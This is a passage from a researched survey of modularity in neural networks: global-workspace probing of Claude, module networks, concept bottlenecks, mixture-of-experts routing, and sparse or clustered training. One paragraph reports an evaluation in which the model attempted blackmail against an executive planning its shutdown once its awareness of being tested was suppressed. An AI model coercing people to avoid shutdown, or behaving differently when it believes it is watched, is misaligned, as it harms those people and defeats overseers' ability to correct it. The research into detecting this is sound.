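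Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and the others "flexible", but they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. This weakens the comparison with the brain. If a task counts as automatic because it survives, then the finding that automatic tasks survive is true by definition. The language and line-length experiments avoid this problem because they compare different uses of the same information.

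Most of a model's activity lies outside the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation at any layer. To see what the rest contains, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. After they excluded entries that merely triggered the next word, at most about 15% belonged to the J-space. Entries outside it included one for the variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

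### Signs of a workspace in the network's structure

The J-space carries meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly show the next token.

To look for something like ignition, the researchers blended the starting vectors of two country names and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the state reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Activity outside the J-space also moved towards one country or the other, though slightly later, so the switch isn't unique to the supposed workspace.

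Capacity is harder to measure than the figure of 25 active vectors suggests. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. Many vectors together may therefore represent one idea, such as "animals".

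Many components should also be able to read a broadcast format. Feed-forward layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but barely amplified the directions that single neurons write to. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the lens selects directions with a large average effect on the output. Attention heads provide more persuasive evidence. When the researchers silenced the 1% of heads in these layers that best relayed J-lens vectors between tokens, the rate at which the model could report an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, but its top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions. Silencing random heads changed that prediction at 2% of positions and did not reduce the reports.

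### Limits and criticism

The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". The researchers tested extensions for longer phrases, with some success. The lens also lists concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected, a problem that tensor products and binding IDs address. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they don't know how information gets selected for the J-space.

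In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. The lens can thus reveal an assessment that affects behaviour. But a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, so the lens could show no sign of it.

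Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the model's other processing. They also asked for better evidence of ignition and competition. The experiment with blended countries, added after their first draft, provides some of the evidence they wanted on ignition. Evidence of competition is mixed. The model could hold two concepts at once with little interference, but when it held one concept while solving an arithmetic problem, the answer appeared in the J-space in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

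Their other main objection is that loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, while information in a transformer passes through the layers only once per token. They acknowledge that successive layers may partly serve the same function as these loops, and that the model's output creates a longer loop when it is fed back as input.

Independent checks are important because Claude's weights are not public. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication appears in the commentaries that Anthropic published with the paper, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

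### Shared words or private languages

Minsky expected agencies to develop private representations and to use one another without sharing a language. The results for countries are evidence against a strong version of this view, because several processes could use the same vector. The shared format also works across human languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

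Line-breaking fits Minsky's picture better, because it uses a count that isn't in the shared format. The swaps for numbers might have failed for a similar reason, although the model's working representation of a number may just not match the vector for its name. A network could use a shared format for unfamiliar combinations of tasks and private ones for routine work.

There is little evidence for the specialists in either picture. Gurnee and colleagues found a candidate for the workspace, but they did not show that the processing outside it divides into self-contained modules. The neurons that Han and colleagues linked to language and to different kinds of reasoning are possible specialists. Researchers could look for the workspace and these neurons in one model, then test whether the same J-lens vector drives neurons from several domains. If each group of neurons responded only to its own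 directions, Minsky's account would look stronger.

### Voices in written reasoning

A model can also pass results to itself through the text it writes. Removing J-space contents hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text stored intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

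Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series, learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that these models learn to imitate a conversation among several perspectives, which it calls a "society of thought". In its experiments, base models rewarded only for accurate reasoning began to show more conversational behaviour. Models first trained on conversational reasoning also improved faster than models trained on monologue-style reasoning.

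These training results suggest that conversation is a useful form for written reasoning, but they don't establish that each voice comes from a different part of the network. A single set of weights can produce a proposal and then an objection to it, and a network with well-separated modules could write a monologue. Conversation might help by prompting the model to question its work, whether or not separate modules do the questioning.

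Results from role-play hint that different voices may share one internal process. When Sonnet 4.5 played characters such as a cynic or a poet, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-lens at the start of its reply, but rarely or never in the text. The model apparently represented the fact that it was playing a part. However, playing one character for a whole reply is different from switching between perspectives while solving a problem.

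To link voices to modules, researchers could label passages in which a model proposes a solution and passages in which it criticises one, then search for neurons or subspaces that matter for each. Ablating those parts should show a double dissociation, in which removing one part impairs proposing but not criticising, and removing the other does the reverse. The dissociation should persist when the same criticism appears in a monologue, since the neurons might otherwise respond only to words such as "wait" and "but". Researchers would also have to check that the neurons in each part interact mainly with each other.

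## Architectures built from separate modules

Searching a trained network for specialized parts takes a lot of work, and the results often depend on the search method. A designer can instead divide the network before training. A neural module network has a part for each operation needed to answer a question. A concept bottleneck model has a number for each concept a human expert would use, and a mixture of experts has many parts with no assigned functions. In every case, what a part does still depends on training.

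### A new network for every question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about images by assembling a different network for each question from a stock of small ones. A standard grammar parser first reduces a question such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" to something like is(red, above(circle)).

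Fixed rules then turn this expression into a layout. "Red" and "circle" become attend modules, which mark places in the image. "Above" becomes a re-attend module, which moves the marks. A combine module merges the two sets of marks, and a measure module turns the result into yes or no. Other questions end with a classify module, which can answer with a colour, for example. The table traces the question through an invented image with four positions.

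| Position | Contents | attend[red] | attend[circle] | re-attend[above] | combine[and] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | Green circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | Red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The re-attend module moves each circle's mark up one row, so the blue circle's mark lands on the red square and the green circle's mark leaves the image. One mark remains after the combination, and the measure module outputs "yes".

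The names suggest these jobs, but the design doesn't enforce them. Andreas and colleagues call the names "a notational convenience". All the modules learn together from images, questions and final answers, and attend[circle] gets no separate training signal for finding circles. The main pressure to find them comes from reuse, because the same weights serve every question that mentions a circle. If all the training questions were about what is above a circle, attend[circle] could mark the places above circles and re-attend[above] could leave the marks unchanged without making any answer wrong.

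On SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the system answered 90.6% correctly. An earlier type of network scored 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer scored 63.0%. When trained only on shorter questions, the system did just as well on questions that needed six modules. But on ordinary photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, while a recurrent network without modules scored 48.8%. The full system scored 54.8%, but it averages the modules' answer with that of a recurrent network that reads the question, so some of its answers may depend little on the modules.

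### Checking the modules against their names

Andreas and colleagues looked at examples from SHAPES and found that the modules behaved as expected. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured this systematically on a harder task, where the network is given two photographs and a sentence and has to predict whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers. A find module should pick out all the dogs, and a filter module should keep only the black ones.

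The researchers supplied the correct layouts and marked by hand what each module should pick out in 536 examples. They scored the modules with F1, which is high only if a module picks out most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposes objects misses some.

| Network | Accuracy | F1 of the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, no modules | 71.7% | – |
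| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count module, hidden context and pre-training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network almost matched the ordinary transformer, but its modules barely performed the tasks they were named for. Its count module received the image features as well as the other modules' output, so it could find the objects to count by itself. In one example, the find module's output was mostly meaningless, yet the count was correct. A count module that only adds up probabilities can't find objects itself, so to report two black dogs, it needs the earlier modules' probabilities to add up to about two.

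The word vectors also carried too much information, because a transformer had already mixed context into them. The vector for "llamas" could include the fact that the sentence was about llamas eating. The find module then picked out no llamas, apparently because none of them was eating. Hiding the other words helped, as did training the find and filter modules beforehand on images with labelled objects.

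Even so, the best F1 was only about half of what was achievable. More faithful modules also didn't reliably make the network better at new types of question. In the experiments with images, the network with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best, but in an experiment with text, extra training for individual modules raised performance on unfamiliar types of question from 32.3 to 78.3. A designer who cares only about accuracy may therefore have little reason to make each module perform the task it is named for.

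### Predictions that pass through human concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first is trained to predict concepts that experts chose, such as whether a knee has bone spurs, and the second predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) tested this design on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds in photographs.

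Models with the bottleneck were about as accurate as standard models on both tasks, and they also predicted the concepts well. On the X-rays, one version needed only a quarter as much data to do about as well as a standard model.

Because the second half uses only the concepts, a person can correct them by hand. Suppose a model grades arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 as

severity = 2 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowed joint.

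The model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.1 and a narrowed joint 0.9, so the severity is 1.1. A radiologist sees clear bone spurs and changes the 0.1 to 1, which raises the severity to 2.9. In some models, concept scores aren't limited to the range 0 to 1. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual practice is then to set the score to its 5th percentile for "no" and its 95th for "yes".

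The gain also depends on which concepts the person checks. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that choosing concepts to correct one at a time generally worked better than choosing whole groups of related concepts, unless the choice was random.

### Leakage

Correcting a concept's number by hand assumes that the number represents only the labeled concept. Leakage occurs when the number also carries other information that the second half of the model learns to use.

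For example, suppose two species of bird both have red wings and differ only in their beaks, and the list of concepts doesn't include beaks. The model can give "red wings" a probability of 0.90 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. Anyone reading the concepts would see "yes" both times, but the second half of the model can tell the species apart by checking whether the number is above 0.95. If a person confirms that a bird of the first species has red wings by setting the number to 1, the model's answer will change from the right species to the wrong one.

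The risk depends on the training method. In joint training, both halves learn at once, so correcting errors in the final answer can lead the first half to encode useful hidden signals in the concepts. In sequential training, the first half is trained only on the concepts. The second half then learns from the first half's predictions and may exploit accidental differences in them. In independent training, the second half learns only from the true concepts, which are usually 0 or 1, so it can't learn to read a hidden code. When the full model is used, however, the second half has to work with probabilities such as 0.6, which were absent from its training data.

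Leakage does not always spoil correction. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tested several ways of choosing which concepts to correct and found qualitatively similar results with joint and independent training.

Another way to test whether a model relies on its labelled concepts is to enter deliberately wrong values for them, which should do little harm if the model gets its answers some other way. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared a design called LDCBM with concept embedding models, which give each concept a whole vector and so leave more room for leakage. Wrong corrections harmed LDCBM more, and right ones helped it almost as much as they helped an ordinary concept bottleneck. LDCBM therefore seems to rely on its concepts more than the concept embedding models do. But the test measures only how much the answer depends on a number, and in the bird example the answer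 depends heavily on a number that doesn't represent the concept it is labelled with.

A model can also predict a concept correctly from unrelated parts of the input. For example, it might predict red wings from the background of the photograph, which would fail on a bird in an unusual place. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used attribution methods to see which parts of the input a model's concepts depended on, and found nothing that corresponded to the concepts' meanings. Attribution methods have their own errors, so this result isn't conclusive.

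### Routers and experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. Their design had several small networks, called experts, with no named roles, and a gating network that set how much each expert counted for a given input. In current language models, the experts usually replace a transformer's feed-forward layers, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites models that use only 2% to 15% of their parameters on any one input, which makes very large models cheaper to run.

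For a token whose state is x, the router multiplies x by a matrix W to give each expert a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, a step called top-k selection, and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ pᵢ × Eᵢ(x), over the k selected experts.

With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. The model doesn't run the other two experts on this token, so the token doesn't contribute to their weight updates during training.

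This can lead to collapse, where a few experts with an early lead end up doing all the work, much as one of Rossigneux and Haroun's competing groups could come to win every time. Language models usually prevent it with a load-balancing penalty,

n × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average probability. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even split gives 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert takes every token with certainty, the penalty is 4. The shares change in jumps, so gradient descent can't adjust them directly, but it can lower the probabilities of the busiest experts.

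Work can be split evenly among modules and still be divided arbitrarily. In 2022, Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie found that end-to-end training did not reliably learn the correct division, even on artificial tasks built to have one.

Experts in language models often specialise more by vocabulary than by subject matter. The developers of Mixtral, an open mixture of experts, looked for experts in particular topics and found no obvious pattern. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the collection.

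*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that a standard mixture-of-experts model chose for them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A single document contains many of these categories and so needs a wide range of experts, which means that a user who wants the model only for medicine can't discard many of them.

### One pool of experts for each document

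Wang and colleagues changed the training so that experts would specialise by subject, without anyone labelling the documents. Their method relies on most documents staying on one topic. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects the experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. The router must then choose each token's experts from this pool. If the pool has 32 experts, every word in an article about kidney disease, including "the", goes to some of the same 32.

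The pool size varies at random between documents, from a minimum of eight experts to all of them. In smaller trial runs with the pool fixed at 32 experts, the model worked well with 32 but worse with more or fewer. Wang and colleagues also had to change the load-balancing penalty. Training systems often calculate it over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards all the experts. The team instead calculated the experts' shares over many more documents, so that a document about kidneys and one about elections could balance each other.

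EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were trained on one trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, with eight active per token. One of the 128 is a shared expert that is always active. The table compares the complete models.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
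| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model, but it does slightly worse on four of the five rows, so its modularity may reduce performance a little.

The benefit appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ran the model on some sample questions, kept the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer and deleted the rest. One sample was enough if it included a few worked examples. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point with 25% of the experts kept and about 3 points with 12.5% kept, while the standard model's fell by about 10 and 15. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss there would leave the standard model barely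 better than chance.

With only eight experts per layer, EMO could still calculate how much longer one boy slept than another, while the standard model repeated the number 2005.

The timing of the pool rule also matters. The researchers took a standard model already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the rule for a final 50 billion tokens of training. The table gives MMLU scores for this model and for EMO.

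| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Rule added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Late training thus produced some modularity, but less than training with the rule from the start.

The subject averages leave out the miscellaneous category "other". In tests on smaller training runs, EMO's subsets did worse in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts are specialised, since no small group should suit a mixture of unrelated questions. They are probably right, but the result also means that a user has to know the subject in advance to benefit.

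When the researchers grouped tokens by EMO's choice of experts, the groups corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. Most tokens in a document fell into the same group. EMO combines the two kinds of modularity, because its designers imposed the pools but the subjects emerged in training.

### What a routing decision encodes

These groups come from patterns across many experts, and a single expert may still have several unrelated functions. Lasy and colleagues tested this possibility in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, two models trained without document pools. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into features, then found the 20 features that most favoured each expert's selection. They had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

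An expert's 20 features should all fall into one cluster if it had one coherent speciality, and would cover about 16.6 clusters if they were random. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert in gpt-oss-20b handled bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

The researchers conclude that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated topics, much as polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. Their prediction of a single cluster is too strict, because even an expert devoted to medicine might cover several of the 50 clusters. But a list that includes both bruises and diodes is hard to describe as one subject.

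Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also scatter a topic. If the model calculates the load-balancing penalty over a small batch with few topics, it can even out the work only by sending each topic to many experts. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that small batches aren't the whole explanation. Their standard model also used the wider load-balancing calculation but still grouped tokens by type of word, and only the model with document pools grouped them by subject.

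RouterInterp turns an expert's features into a written description of when the router selects that expert. For each of 45 features per expert, it shows a language model passages where the feature is active, including some in which the token went to the expert and some in which it didn't. A second language model then tests the description by using it to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that went to the expert.

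| Basis for predicting the expert's passages | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Answering yes every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the passages selected using the descriptions included, on average, about 10 of the 15 correct ones and about 11 wrong ones. The descriptions are clearly better than word lists, but a person who relied on them would often be mistaken.

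The router's behaviour is more predictable than the descriptions suggest. A simple classifier that used the features themselves predicted individual routing decisions with an F1 of 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 in one layer of OLMoE. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.30 and 0.56, respectively. The token therefore explains much of the routing in OLMoE but far less in gpt-oss-20b, where context matters more.

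### Whether a labelled part is an understood part

An accurate label can still leave most of a part unexplained. RouterInterp describes when the router selects an expert, but two experts that received exactly the same tokens could do completely different things with them. Learning what an expert does requires studying its output or the neurons inside it. In a concept bottleneck, the label specifies what a number should mean but doesn't explain how the model computes it.

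Sharkey and colleagues proposed that whether a part is understood depends on what someone wants to do with it. By that standard, EMO's groups of experts are understood well enough to save memory. A user only needs to know that the experts kept for medicine can answer medical questions, and the tests measured this directly.

Wang and colleagues suggest more ambitious uses, such as disabling the experts linked to gambling in a product for children, or restricting access to biomedical knowledge that could be misused. These uses require evidence that the remaining experts can't perform the task, not only that the labelled experts can. Gradient routing, a training method that confines learning from chosen data to chosen parts of a network, is designed to produce this kind of separation.

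They also propose monitoring which experts a model uses. If a model relies heavily on creative-writing experts to answer a maths question, a developer might want to investigate. This monitoring would be useful only if those experts did little besides creative writing. In models like the ones Lasy and colleagues studied, one expert can handle both bruises and diodes, so an apparent mismatch may be part of the expert's normal use.

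## Training networks so that their parts can be separated

Building modules into an architecture fixes their boundaries before training. Researchers can instead take an ordinary network and change how it trains so that separable parts form. They can penalize long connections, favor weights within clusters, limit the network to a small number of nonzero weights, or let certain data update only certain weights. None of these methods guarantees that the network will divide its work in a way that helps people understand it.

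### Giving neurons a place

Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections made networks modular, but their networks evolved rather than learning by gradient descent. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) added a similar penalty to training by gradient descent. The paper starts from the observation that longer connections in a brain require more resources, while artificial neurons have no location. Two artificial neurons in the same layer can therefore trade places, keeping their connections, without changing what the network computes.

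Their method, brain-inspired modular training, first gives every neuron a position. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and the rows are stacked above one another. The second step adds the cost of the connections to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (length × |weight|),

where λ sets how much the cost matters. (The constants carry a small charge too.) If all connections had the same length, this would be L1 regularisation, a common penalty that shrinks weights wherever they are. With positions, a long connection has to improve the predictions more than a short one to be worth keeping.

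The third step swaps neurons. Suppose two neighbouring rows each have neurons at positions 0 and 1, and the rows are 0.1 apart. The lower left neuron connects to the upper right one, and the lower right neuron connects to the upper left one, each with a weight of 3. Measured along the grid, each connection is 1.1 long, so the cost is 2 × 3 × 1.1 = 6.6. Swapping the two upper neurons reduces each length to 0.1 and the cost to 0.6. This change would be hard to make by gradient descent, which would have to shrink two useful weights and grow replacements, and the network would make more errors in the meantime. A swap doesn't change the network's outputs. In most of the experiments, the program tried swapping only the most strongly connected neurons, every 200 training steps, and kept the swaps that lowered the total cost.

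The resulting networks are sparse enough to draw. When one output depended only on the second and fourth inputs and another only on the first and third, the network split into two parallel parts. When the task was to calculate

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²),

one layer ended up with a single active neuron, and its activation closely followed the quantity under the root.

A network that added numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, which are easy to see in the drawing but don't do three different jobs. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The modules seem more likely to add up partial evidence, as the different step sizes did in Nanda and colleagues' network, than to work by majority voting, which is Liu and colleagues' comparison. If each module could usually find the answer alone, the other two should have stayed accurate without the third.

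With this method, accuracy stayed at 100% on three classification tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits. On the four tasks measured by loss, the loss remained low but rose by 28% on one task and by a factor of 2.5 to 11 on the others. All the experiments were small enough to run on a laptop processor in two hours or less.

Liu and Tegmark, with two other researchers, later applied the method to recurrent networks in *Growing Brains* (2023). *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reused the swapping step in reinforcement learning. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the modules help an automatic search for circuits. To find neurons that detect closed loops in handwritten digits, the search copied activations from a picture of an 8 into a run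 on a picture of a 3, or from a 6 into a 5. Nainani reports that the search was faster and found better, sparser circuits than with four other training methods. However, an 8 differs from a 3 in more than its loops, so some of the neurons may detect other strokes. The network was also a small digit classifier, the kind that people least need automatic tools to study.

### Rewarding clusters

A more direct approach is to measure how well a network's weights fit into clusters and reward it for a high score. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define a clusterability measure for one layer's weight matrix:

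C = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the first input and first output form one cluster.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 3 |

The weights inside the clusters are the two 3s, so C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 18/20 = 0.9. Without squaring, the share would be 6/8 = 0.75. Squaring makes a few large weights between clusters count for more than many small ones. If the weights are spread evenly over k equal clusters, C is about 1/k.

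The researchers first looked for two clusters in a network trained in the ordinary way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used a version of the spectral method that Filan and colleagues used to find groups with a low normalised cut. The best clustering had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, so roughly 40% of the squared weight crossed between the clusters.

They then trained networks to minimise

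ordinary loss − λ × C,

with λ set to 40 for the results they report. They didn't need to find good clusters beforehand. They divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and let training arrange the work around those boundaries. Starting from better clusters gave no lasting advantage. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully clustered, which means that a C of 1 need not rule out a correct solution.

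The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each class of image in CIFAR-10, the researchers automatically removed connections that made no difference and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The penalty could not have achieved this just by deleting weights, because it applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters (about 0.4%).

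The evidence that the clusters specialise is much weaker. An earlier version of the paper said that clusters specialised in different classes of image and that this made the network more interpretable. The later version concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". The researchers also trained a version of Google's Gemma language model on chemistry questions in several categories. Its clusters did not specialise by category, and the model performed worse than the one trained without the penalty.

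The result for GPT-2 was more ambiguous. The researchers split its layers into four clusters and tested each cluster with the other three switched off. In the modular version, most examples that any cluster could handle were handled by only one or two. In the ordinary version, three or four clusters could often handle the same example. The modular clusters might have specialised in different examples, or each might have become less capable. Single clusters in the modular version failed on about 80% of examples, which favours the second explanation.

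C depends only on where the weights are, so training can raise it without giving the clusters different functions, much as Béna and Goodman's two groups of neurons stayed unspecialised. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail and a better method would first identify the sub-tasks.

### Allowing very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) set a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, whereas the first two methods only penalize weights. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are in use, and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000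 is nonzero. A milder limit on activations keeps about a quarter of them.

Limiting each neuron to a few incoming weights makes it hard for a network to spread a concept across many neurons. A neuron with five incoming weights cannot read a concept stored across 500 neurons, so training favors storing it in a few.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask of on-off switches, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights, except that each switch controls a node, such as a neuron or a single number that an attention head reads. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over ordinary training text. They searched for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about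 86%.

At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. One of the smallest decides how to end a string. In Python, a string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has to end with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
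2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the current position. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

Suppose the second neuron has a value of 2 at a double mark and −2 at a single one, and the head gives 95% of its attention to the opening mark and the rest to tokens where the value is zero. The head then outputs 1.9 for a double mark or −1.9 for a single one, and the sign determines the choice.

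The two neurons and the head's two relevant channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The researchers found that some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data. The descriptions of the other nodes apply only to this task.

A second circuit allowed a stronger test. It determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model made this mistake,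 and so did dense models of similar ability. As the researchers also predicted from the circuit, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the sparse model mistake a flat list for a nested one. Predicting errors in the intact model meets the standard of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues proposed better than finding a small circuit does.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights waste most of that capacity. Allowing fewer non-zero weights also makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but the researchers haven't kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero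 weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model as a guide to an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about when a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, but they offer a way to reduce the computation needed, because the sparse model would only have to cover the behaviour being studied.

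### Whether the pruned circuits are real

A small circuit can still be unfaithful to the full network. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance, which suggests that the circuit matters. They also said that their circuits fell short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires that a supposedly irrelevant node's activation can be replaced with any value it normally takes without harming performance, whereas their method replaces it only with the average. It also requires that two values that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable, and often they were not.

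In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on short children's stories and concluded that the problem is serious. The basic finding mostly held up, since sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But several further tests suggested that the search was creating some mechanisms as well as finding existing ones.

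One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" if it mentioned a male name and "when" if it mentioned a female one. Nothing in the model's training had taught it this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed only about ten nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is reassuring, but a faithful method should have found no circuit.

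Another test compared nodes before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned version, it spread its attention evenly over the sentence and still worked, because the remaining nodes were active only at names. One node signalled male names in the full model and female names in the pruned one.

The most telling test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which should continue with "him". A model can get this right by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender from the second. Both methods give the same answer when the two people differ in gender, and the search used only sentences of that kind. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and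 they got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong. The result of the search depended on its random starting point.

Pruning can produce a small, accurate circuit that contributes nothing to the full model's success. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of the right answer, another subtracts 5, and the real mechanism elsewhere adds 3. A search that may delete any node can keep only the node that adds 5, even though the node that subtracts 5 cancels its effect in the full model.

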